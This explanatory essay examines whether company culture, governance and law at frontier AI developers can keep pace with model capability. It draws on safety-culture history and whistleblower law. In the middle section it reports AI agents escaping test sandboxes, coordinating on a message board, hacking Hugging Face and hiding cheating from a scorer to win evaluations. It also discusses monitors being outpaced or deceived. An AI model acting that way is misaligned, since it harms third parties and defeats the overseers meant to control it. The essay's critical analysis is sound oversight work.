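# What would have to change for safety and ethics to keep pace with AI capability: company culture, corporate governance and legal oversight

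## What does it mean for safety and ethics to keep pace with AI capability?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence when it is built. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or xAI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the National Law Review.

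Developers say their safeguards will grow with their models, and some politicians want the law to do the same. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader AI safety bill in 2024, he wrote that any effective framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", as quoted in an analysis of SB 53 for the California Assembly. Hardly anyone would disagree, partly because the phrase leaves open how to measure pace and who has to keep up.

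The question has become more pressing. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that risks that used to be hypothetical are now documented: models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and serious as models improve.

### From training to release

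The developer first trains the model on huge amounts of text, code and images, using thousands of chips, often for months, and then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. In practice the chief executive and the heads of research decide when to start and how much computing power to use, because they control the chips and the budget. No US law requires them to ask permission.

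Staff then test the model, often during training. They look for dangerous capabilities (could it help a novice make a biological weapon, or break into a company's network?) and for harmful tendencies such as deceiving users. A developer's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework should determine what happens after a bad result, but the testers rarely make the final decision. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was far enough below the danger thresholds. Companies can also rewrite these rules quickly. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them dated between February and July 2026.

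Outsiders sometimes examine models at this stage, mostly by invitation. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026 that let the US government test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In August the White House and the leading companies agreed on a wider framework for government review, which is also voluntary, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Critics doubt that this is much of a check. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points out that an outside auditor needs data and computing power that the companies largely control.

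Developers often use a model internally, to write code or run experiments, before they release it to the public. This internal deployment may not start with a clear decision, because the model can pass from testers to researchers to engineers until, within a month, half the company is using it. Increasingly, the model works as an agent, carrying out a series of actions without a person approving each one. SB 53 covers internal deployment, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists managing catastrophic risk from internal use among the things the law expects developers to address.

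Senior management usually decides whether to release a model, sometimes with the board. SB 53 requires the developer to publish a transparency report by the time it makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to others. Much of what Mayer Brown lists for that report is basic, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the developer. After release, the developer still has to watch for misuse and fix what it missed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers adopting "defence-in-depth", meaning that they put safeguards at the training, deployment and monitoring stages so that one failure does less damage. At each of those stages, though, the person who normally decides whether to continue works for the developer.

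### Culture, governance and legal oversight

What that person does depends on company culture, corporate governance and legal oversight. Culture is what people do without being asked, including whether an engineer who sees something odd reports it even though the report will delay a launch. Governance is who holds power inside the company, meaning the board, the chief executive and anyone else who can block a decision. Legal oversight is what outsiders such as regulators and courts can compel the company to do. Each of the three fails without the others.

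Without governance, a good culture produces warnings that no one acts on. Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model cybersecurity months before the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One newspaper's account of internal emails is weak evidence about a whole company, but if the account is right, staff noticed the danger and spoke up without getting the company to act.

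Governance without culture fails less visibly, because the company's formal safeguards still look excellent. A board can set up a risk committee with real power to block a launch, but the committee can end up blocking nothing because engineers treat its forms as a formality and don't tell it about strange test results.

A company that has both still has competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original safety policy included a promise to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place in time. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describes how Anthropic dropped this guarantee, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense while rivals raced ahead. Whatever the merits of that reasoning, a company is free to withdraw a promise it made alone. Outside rules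 that bind every competitor remove at least some of the reason to do so.

With law alone, governments have trouble finding out what happens inside AI companies. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as trusting companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies power to verify it. If staff miss a problem or keep quiet about it, the company has no accurate evidence to disclose. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a legislature may entrench rules that don't work if it acts early, but may leave the public exposed if it waits.

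### What "ethics" adds to "safety"

Much of the argument about frontier AI concerns catastrophic risk. According to the National Law Review, SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that encourages one teenager to self-harm falls far below that threshold. So does a hiring tool that marks down a hundred thousand applicants from one ethnic group, because the harm is spread across many separate rejections.

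A commentary in Fortune (2026) lists labour market disruption, autonomous weapons, child safety, mass surveillance and the loss of human oversight among the risks that few serious people in the industry dispute. Some harms occur because a product fails, as when a chatbot harms a child or a lending model discriminates, and better testing might catch these failures. But a targeting system that picks out the right person to kill, or an agent that does an accountant's job well enough for the firm to let the accountant go, is working as its makers intended. Testing can't settle whether anyone should have built or sold such a product. Somebody has to decide what the company will refuse to do, or what society will forbid or pay for.

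Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, would broadly have a federally overseen industry body set safety standards for the most advanced models and use existing laws, suitably adapted, to address harms from widely used applications. This split is sensible up to a point, but it leaves everyday harms to laws written before the products existed, and those harms also change as companion chatbots become more persuasive and office agents more competent. Duball notes that some US states have started to write new rules for chatbots and automated decisions.

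### Preconditions, and a test for them

A precondition here means something without which safeguards will fall behind as models grow more capable. Having enough people or software to check what AI agents do is a plausible one. The test for any candidate is whether, as capability rises, the safeguard grows by itself, grows only when someone deliberately enlarges it, or does not grow at all.

If an automatic check runs whenever an agent acts, the number of checks grows with the number of actions, and no manager has to approve the increase. A team of human reviewers grows only if someone hires more reviewers. A fixed exam for dangerous skills doesn't grow at all, and once every new model gets full marks, it can no longer be used to distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. Even a monitor that reads every action falls behind if the agent becomes too clever for the monitor to follow.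 Most safeguards probably need a deliberate decision to keep pace, and culture, governance and law determine whether anyone makes that decision when it is expensive.

An example shows how much there is to decide. A hypothetical company reviews 90% of its AI agents' actions. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, Epoch AI, November 2026) uses chip sales and an index of chip performance to estimate how fast the world's capacity to run AI agents is growing. If the number of actions the company's agents take grows at the same rate, then for every 100 actions they take today, they will take 460 a year from now.

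If the company keeps reviewing 90% of actions, it can truthfully say that its standards haven't slipped, but the number of unreviewed actions will have risen from 10 to 46. To hold that number at 10, it must cut the unreviewed share from 10% to about 2.2% (10% ÷ 4.6), which means reviewing about 97.8% of actions. In general, if coverage is *c* and the number of actions multiplies by *g*, coverage must rise to 1 − (1 − *c*)/*g* to keep the number of unreviewed actions constant.

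| Growth in actions | Total actions | Unreviewed at 90% coverage | Coverage that holds unreviewed actions at 10 | Reviews required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 90% | 90 |
| 4.6-fold (one year at Li's rate) | 460 | 46 | 97.8% | 450 |
| 8-fold (three doublings) | 800 | 80 | 98.8% | 790 |
| 21-fold (two years at Li's rate) | 2,116 | 212 | 99.5% | 2,106 |

The reviews in the last column cost money. After a year, the company needs five times as many as before, so reviewing has to grow slightly faster than the activity under review. If people do the reviews, the company needs five times as many reviewers, or each reviewer has to work five times as fast.

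The assumption that actions grow with capacity may be reasonable for the world as a whole. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, was apparently growing much faster than supply, so capacity plausibly limits how much agents do. Inside a frontier developer, actions could grow far faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026 include an estimate that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. That estimate measures spending rather than actions, and monthly doubling is unlikely to last, but three months of it would produce the 8-fold row in the table. A shortage of chips also makes AI review harder, because AI reviewers need computing power that the company could otherwise use for its products.

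Even if the number of unreviewed actions stays constant, the danger may grow. If a more capable agent can do twice as much damage with each unreviewed action, the company has to review about 98.9% of actions after a year to keep the danger level. But a company that picks out the riskiest actions for review can leave many harmless ones unreviewed and be quite safe at 90%. The arithmetic shows only that safety can fall behind capability even when a company reviews a constant percentage of actions.

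### Rival starting points

People who think self-regulation is enough expect companies to make these decisions without being forced to. An essay in City Journal says self-regulation offers the best prospect of sensible measures. In September 2026, five developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary pledge at the White House on internal controls and outside audits. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomes the pledge as a largely positive step. Supporters of binding oversight think it lets companies judge their own conduct, and Duball found no announced means of enforcing it. *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight. Thomas takes a position between the two, proposing that the industry write binding rules under government supervision,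 as parts of finance do. Others believe that no safeguard can keep pace and that development should stop. They expect each generation of models to outgrow its checks before anyone has finished building them, so they think more reviewers and stricter laws would only delay the failure. Their position goes further than the calls to slow down from within the industry, which have come most loudly from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

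These camps disagree about facts as well as values. The case for self-regulation weakens if companies keep putting off expensive safeguards when a rival is close behind. Binding oversight is unlikely to work if regulators can't understand what they are inspecting. The case for stopping depends heavily on whether the checks that grow by themselves can still catch a model more capable than the ones they were designed for.

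## What would have to change in company culture?

Safety culture means the shared habits that determine whether people in an organisation notice, report and act on danger when doing so takes time or money. Researchers have studied it for about forty years in nuclear plants, on aircraft carriers and at NASA, and their findings suggest what to look for in an AI company.

### Chernobyl, aircraft carriers and the space shuttle

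The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, introduced the phrase "safety culture" in a report on the Chernobyl reactor explosion of April 1986. The group defined it in 1991. Roughly, an organisation has a safety culture if its people and procedures put safety first, so that each safety problem gets the attention it deserves.

The 1986 report mostly blamed the operators, who had broken rules during a test. In 1992 the group revised its account and put more weight on the reactor's design and the institutions behind it. Tests at another Soviet plant in 1983 had shown that lowering the control rods, which should cut a reactor's power, could briefly raise it. The designers told other plants and promised changes, but nobody made them before Chernobyl exploded. People who knew more than the operators could have prevented the accident earlier.

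Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, asked why some dangerous organisations, which they called high-reliability organisations, have so few accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts described flight operations on US aircraft carriers. Even the most junior sailor on deck has the authority and the duty to suspend flying on seeing a danger, without asking a superior first. The navy doesn't punish sailors who turn out to be wrong. In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), Weick and Sutcliffe tell the story of a seaman who reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders sent the aircraft in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they held a ceremony to commend the seaman for reporting the loss.

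*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, examines the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people, because rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in the cold. Hot gas had damaged the seals on earlier flights, which the design did not allow for, but the shuttle had returned safely. Each time, engineers studied the damage, found a reason to think it tolerable and cleared the next flight, so they came to accept more and more damage as normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Her account is uncomfortable because she found so little rule-breaking. The engineers followed NASA's procedures and wrote down their reasoning.

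The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold. NASA managers challenged their data, and the company's managers then overruled the engineers. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later complained that they had been expected to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove that a launch was safe.

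Charles Perrow, another sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that when a system is complex and its parts affect each other quickly, small faults will sometimes combine in ways nobody could have foreseen. On this view, a good culture makes disasters rarer but can't rule them out. People who want to stop AI development believe something similar about AI.

### Habits an outsider could check

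"Culture" sounds vague, but much of this research comes down to behaviour that leaves records.

| Habit | What to ask the company | Where the answer would be |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping work | Who can halt a test or a training run without a manager's permission, and how often does anyone do it? | A log of halts, including false alarms |
| Burden of proof | When staff disagree about a danger, does work go on until someone proves it real, or stop until someone rules it out? | Minutes of launch and test reviews |
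| Bad news | How long does a warning take to reach someone who can act on it, and what happens to the person who gave it? | Dated messages and the careers of the senders |
| Near misses | Does someone explain a close call before the work restarts? | Dates of the investigation and the restart |

The log should include false alarms, because if nobody ever stops work needlessly, people are probably afraid to stop it. Counts of reported problems are also easy to misread. When Amy Edmondson compared hospital teams in the 1990s, she found that the better-led ones reported more medication errors. She concluded that their nurses were probably more willing to admit mistakes. An AI company that reports twice as many incidents as a rival may be twice as dangerous or may just be looking harder for problems.

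The sociologist Ron Westrum, who studied how organisations handle information, sorted them by whether they punish, ignore or train messengers. Ignoring messengers can stop a warning just as well as punishing them.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability and had confined the agents to isolated computers. The agents got out through flaws in a shared software service. They then used login details that people had left exposed on the internet, and between July 11 and July 13 they took control of some of Hugging Face's servers. No one had told them to do this; they were trying to get a good score by cheating.

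In the earliest known warning, emailed months before the break-in, two employees told top executives they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The New York Times saw the messages and described them in September, in a story Business Standard also published as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

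They were right about the gap, though they may not have had this test in mind. OpenAI has software that checks a model's chain of thought, the notes the model writes as it reasons, for signs of trouble. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that this software did not run on the evaluations in question. It estimated that the system it uses now would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

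The next warning came from inside the research operation. In May, agents in training began using the shared software service as a message board to leave notes for one another, and by May 26 they had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw agents going online without permission, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

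A month later, on June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation in which agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to be stopped. Over the following week, agents gained more control over the shared service, and late on July 4 their activity overloaded it and took it down.

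On July 5 OpenAI opened a security incident. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service, so they took it offline, closed the route the agents had found and rebuilt the service. The hacking evaluations resumed on July 7. A few minutes after midnight on July 8, by the report's timestamps, agents were on the internet again, and later that day they set up a new message board. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own agents until July 20. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that for about a week the company did not know what its agents had done.

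The staff on call understandably let the evaluation run, because an alert about hacking during a hacking test looks like a sign that the test is working. The engineers Vaughan studied reasoned in much the same way, finding an explanation for each odd result that let the work continue. Judging the decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts that month had turned out to be harmless. Still, pausing one test for a day would have been a minor delay, and the agents were running a message board, which the test did not call for.

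The failure to pass on bad news is harder to excuse. One team saw the message board in May, and the responders who traced the alert in June also knew about it. Yet OpenAI reported that on July 5 and 6, nearly six weeks after the board was first seen, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that it existed or what the agents' communication meant.

The same gap undermined the response to the July outage, a useful near miss that had exposed the danger before any outsider was harmed. The responders treated the outage as a software flaw and fixed it, then restarted the evaluations within two days without finding out why agents with separate tasks were working together. The agents' notes contained more evidence, but no one was reading them. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized," and carried on.

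Nearly everything known about the missed warnings of May and June comes from OpenAI itself. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated the agents' behaviour separately, but only for the week of July 7 to 13.

Outsiders who reported security flaws to OpenAI also had trouble. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. OpenAI's head of security responded with scorn in a shared chat channel, then apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. In September, another group reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats, but nobody at OpenAI dealt with the report until one of them contacted friends at the company. Both accounts come from the New York Times investigation, as retold in Chinese in 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026).

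Five people told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Their complaints suggest that the answer the two employees got was not an isolated response from one executive. But those earlier concerns were mostly about spies and thieves, so they don't show that anyone foresaw runaway agents.

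### OpenAI's reply and what it changed

OpenAI disputes that it ignores concerns. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said that it takes every security report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, but conceded that it needed to improve its practices faster, according to 凤凰网. When Reuters asked about the employees' concerns, another spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said OpenAI was among the world's most targeted organisations and invested heavily in security. Neither spokesperson addressed the executives' alleged replies to the two employees.

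OpenAI was franker about the warnings of May and June. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a blog post the same day it wrote "should have". Sabin (2026) notes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that state attorneys general were already looking into the incident by then, and a company in that position has reasons to admit as little as it can. Sabin adds that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

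OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on models that it meant to release. It put its largest planned training run on hold, along with many other research jobs that did not yet meet a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Fortune (2026) called this the first time that OpenAI had paused any development over safety. The break-in was only part of the reason. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published by OpenAI, also cites early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, might cross the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. The company had already promised to pause development if a model crossed that threshold. Keeping a promise that holds up its own work is a good sign, but it is not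 quite the same as listening to staff.

The change most relevant to culture is OpenAI's rule for responding to safety alerts. Software now monitors the chain of thought of agents in training and testing, and pages staff when it finds something dangerous. If staff get one of the most severe alerts and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule the work stops unless someone can show that it is safe, which is the standard Boisjoly thought NASA had abandoned. If the rule had applied on June 27 and the software had ranked that alert as severe, the staff on call would have needed a reason to let the evaluation continue. OpenAI is also writing down which teams must respond to misbehaving models, and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

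The rule could still break down as alerts increase. Suppose the software sends 20 severe alerts a day and each takes the full 30 minutes to check, which adds up to ten hours of work. If alerts grow as fast as the world's capacity to run agents, which Li put at 4.6-fold in a year, there will be 92 a day and 46 hours of work. Unless OpenAI hires more responders or the software gets better at filtering out false alarms, tired staff will start dismissing alerts without checking them because the last fifty were harmless. OpenAI says it eventually wants to automate shutdowns for severe problems. That would remove the fatigue, but only for problems the software recognises, so employees with worries that no monitor has flagged will still need managers who listen.

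The first results were mixed. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI disclosed in late September that its new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, off the internet, and that a review had found earlier unauthorised access that nobody had noticed at the time. The company again paused training of its most advanced models and said it would not release Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. OpenAI was still slow to detect problems, but it stopped more quickly than before, and this time it apparently put its researchers' objections ahead of the release date.

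OpenAI has also moved money and people into security. In August an executive reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. In November the company announced a temporary "security sprint" in which an outside firm would help its staff attack its own systems to find weaknesses. AsiaOne quotes Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, as writing that with competition so intense, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, the new habits will be tested when a rival is about to launch something better and there hasn't been a break-in for months.

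### Why ethics staff lose arguments

Staff who look out for discrimination, manipulation or harm to children often have nothing as dramatic to show as the break-ins that security staff can point to. Several groups of researchers interviewed staff working on these harms in the years before companies ran thousands of AI agents.

*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) reports interviews with "ethics owners" in Silicon Valley, its term for employees responsible for ethics across a company. It found that they tended to fall back on the industry's existing beliefs, such as that good engineers can resolve ethical questions on their own, that every problem has a technical fix and that the market limits what a company can afford to do. Their work on ethics was then limited to what the company already knew how to do, such as running a workshop or building a software tool.

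For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. Most said their companies acted only when outsiders such as journalists or regulators pushed them. Nobody was clearly accountable for responsible AI work, which often wasn't part of anyone's defined role. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues spoke to 25 people and found that companies' ethics policies had little connection with what their product teams did. *It's about Power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) looks beyond specialists, drawing on a survey of 115 software engineers and interviews with 21. Many had ethical concerns, but insecure jobs and their employers' incentives limited what they could do about them.

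These are small samples of people who agreed to talk, and frustrated people may be more likely to agree. But their accounts are consistent with each other, and the pressures they describe add up. Suppose a team plans to launch a companion chatbot in June, and an ethics specialist thinks it will make lonely teenagers dependent on it. The team's bonuses and promotions depend on the launch. The team can measure sign-ups by the hour, but any harm would appear a year later, and the team's metrics wouldn't capture it. The specialist can advise but not block, so they have to persuade the team, and each argument uses up goodwill. If the specialist wins and the harm never happens, the delay looks unnecessary. If the company then reorganises, as Ali and colleagues found technology companies often do, the specialist has to build goodwill again with people they don't know.

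Speaking up is therefore personally risky. Ali and colleagues found that this risk most affected people from marginalised groups, who often already had the least secure standing. A company can keep a sincere ethics team for years without ever changing a product because of its work.

Frontier developers have shown the same pattern with catastrophic risks, which they say they take most seriously. In 2024 OpenAI squeezed safety tests of its model GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, and sent invitations to the launch party before the tests began, according to a Washington Post story summarised by The Decoder. "We basically failed at the process," one employee said. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that year that the company's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything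 down, NZ Herald reported. In 2025 Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, complained that a company post about its approach to safety treated worries as alarmist unless someone had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" (Fortune, 2025). Kokotajlo and Brundage are critics who left and may remember the worst, but the two employees who wrote to executives before the Hugging Face break-in describe the same thing from inside.

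These people lost because the launch date was fixed and their objections could be overruled, not because they lacked a channel for their concerns. To change that, a company could set the date only after the tests are finished, and promote people for a well-judged delay as readily as for a launch. It could also require whoever overrules a warning to write down the reason and sign it. Executives may consider the decision more carefully if they have to sign a statement such as "we are going ahead without better monitoring in order to release on time."

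### Can anyone regulate a culture?

Some people think that none of this is a matter for the law. Legislation can require a company to appoint a safety officer, but it can't make engineers care about safety. And once regulators start to score culture, for example by requiring good staff survey results before a product launch, companies will learn to produce good scores whether or not their culture has improved.

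Regulators in other industries assess culture mostly by watching what people do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants. When they find a fault, they look at whether bad habits contributed to it, such as managers failing to act on problems that workers reported. If a plant performs badly enough, the commission can ask for an independent assessment of its safety culture. The commission's 2011 policy statement on safety culture describes the traits it expects, such as an environment in which people feel free to raise concerns, but the statement is not a binding rule.

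The system has failed badly at least once. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. Staff had seen acid deposits for years, and the commission had recently let the owner postpone an inspection. The plant stayed shut for two years, and the commission examined its safety culture before allowing it to restart.

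Aviation has a similarly mixed record. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress ordered an expert review of the company's safety culture. The reviewers studied staff surveys, interviewed more than 250 people and reported in 2024 that senior managers and the rest of the company had very different ideas of how healthy that culture was. The finding was useful, but it came five years after the second crash. These cases suggest that outsiders can recognise a bad culture when they have access and time. They are much worse at certifying that a culture is sound, so a law that relied on such certificates would be risky.

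AI differs from these industries because the system being inspected can try to evade inspection, unlike corroding metal. The agents in the Hugging Face incident looked for weak points, shared what they found and worked to hide their cheating from the automated scorer. According to Forlini, METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board and 70,000 messages between them. OpenAI found little sign that the agents had tried to deceive human reviewers, and the logs its monitors read were intact. A later model might deceive reviewers or tamper with the logs, and then even honest and attentive staff could be working from false records.

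Frontier developers also have less time to learn what normal looks like. A carrier's crew repeats the same landing thousands of times, and a reactor's design barely changes in decades, but frontier developers change their models every few months. When OpenAI restarted its evaluations in July, agents were back on the internet within about a day. A yearly culture survey would be far too slow to keep up with such changes, though it might show whether staff still felt able to stop a run.

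After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear plant operators set up their own body to inspect one another, because they feared that another accident anywhere could shut them all down. AI companies share some of that fear, but a developer that pauses also loses customers to its rivals.

AI companies can stop work more easily than nuclear plants or aircraft carriers can. Shutting down a reactor can leave a city short of power, and a pilot whom the deck crew waves off may be low on fuel. Stopping an evaluation wastes some computing time and perhaps means missing a deadline. The bigger difference is who must agree before work resumes. Davis-Besse could not restart until its regulator agreed, but no law required OpenAI to ask anyone outside the company before it resumed its evaluations on July 7.

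## Can employees report dangers without losing their jobs?

Employees are often the only people who see an unreleased model misbehave or hear an executive decide to continue anyway. No US regulator keeps inspectors at frontier developers, so when OpenAI restarted its evaluations, only people who worked for OpenAI were in a position to object. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive who wrote a critical memoir about the company, told an audience in London in November that legislators, journalists and courts have to look in from outside, whereas "the people who know are on the inside," according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026).

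### Dangerous but legal

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, such as a nurse who reports a hospital's false billing. They may not cover a researcher who thinks the company is about to train a model that nobody can monitor, because often no law clearly forbids training one.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to let staff criticise them openly as long as trade secrets were protected. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Their most contentious request was that companies not punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels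 had failed.

### Contracts, shares and trade secrets

Safety researchers sign agreements not to share confidential information, which includes nearly everything they see at work. Such agreements discourage AI workers from making disclosures, says Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to the committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to free victims of crime or workplace harassment from such agreements, but as he described it, the plan would do little for an engineer worried about a model. Wynn-Williams wants the change to also cover agreements people have already signed.

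A non-disparagement agreement goes further, since it can forbid criticism based entirely on public information. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign one for life. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo refused in 2024, putting nearly $2 million of shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. According to CapEdge, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that summer that it had removed the non-disparagement clauses and its power to cancel vested shares, which are shares an employee has already earned.

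Shares can keep people quiet even without such clauses. Suppose a researcher is granted $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. If the company fires her after one year, she loses $3 million. While the company is private, it may also control when she can sell the $1 million in shares that have vested.

Trade secret law has a narrow exception for whistleblowers. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets people reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. The exception does not cover a researcher who reports that their company is doing something dangerous but legal.

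### What the law protects

California's SB 53 and a bill in the US Congress are meant to fill this gap. The EU instead applies its general whistleblower directive to breaches of its AI Act.

| | SB 53 | EU directive, applied to the AI Act | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Covers AI Act breaches since August 2026 | A bill, in committee since May 2025 |
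| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors and former staff | Employees and contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act, including acts that defeat its purpose | Violations of federal law, security lapses, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
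| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate or fix the problem | The employer or the authorities, and in some cases the public | Congress, the Justice Department or the employer |
| Remedy | Court orders and lawyers' fees, with a heavy burden of proof on the employer | The employer must prove it had other grounds; national law sets the rest | Reinstatement and double back pay |

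SB 53 protects reports about legal conduct, which is an advance, but few people qualify. It covers people who manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These are, roughly, incidents in which a model or its theft causes death or injury, or in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The law does not cover contractors, or a product manager who happens to see something alarming. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards.

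California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, narrows this gap because it protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of a statute to the government or a superior. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. An engineer outside the safety team who reports that the company skipped a promised test is therefore reporting a breach of state law, so the general law applies.

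Neither law helps much with everyday harms that no statute forbids. According to Demand Progress' *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), in January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive who had warned that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were too weak. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her warnings and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Whoever is right, a warning that a product will harm its users one at a time falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation, and that her former colleagues will have noticed this.

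The EU's protection is wider because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so failing to do so breaks the law. The EU's whistleblower directive also overrides confidentiality agreements when a person reasonably believes that disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach. But most frontier developers' research staff work in the United States. Someone in San Francisco can report to the EU's AI Office, which opened a secure channel for this in November 2025, but would struggle to enforce European job protection against a Californian employer.

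The federal bill would cover the whole country. Senators from both parties sponsor it, and 22 groups have written in support of it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Legisletter's page on the bill, *S. 1792*, listed no action in the 13 months to June 2026. The National Whistleblower Center, one of the 22 groups, was still campaigning for it in October. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

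### The companies' own channels

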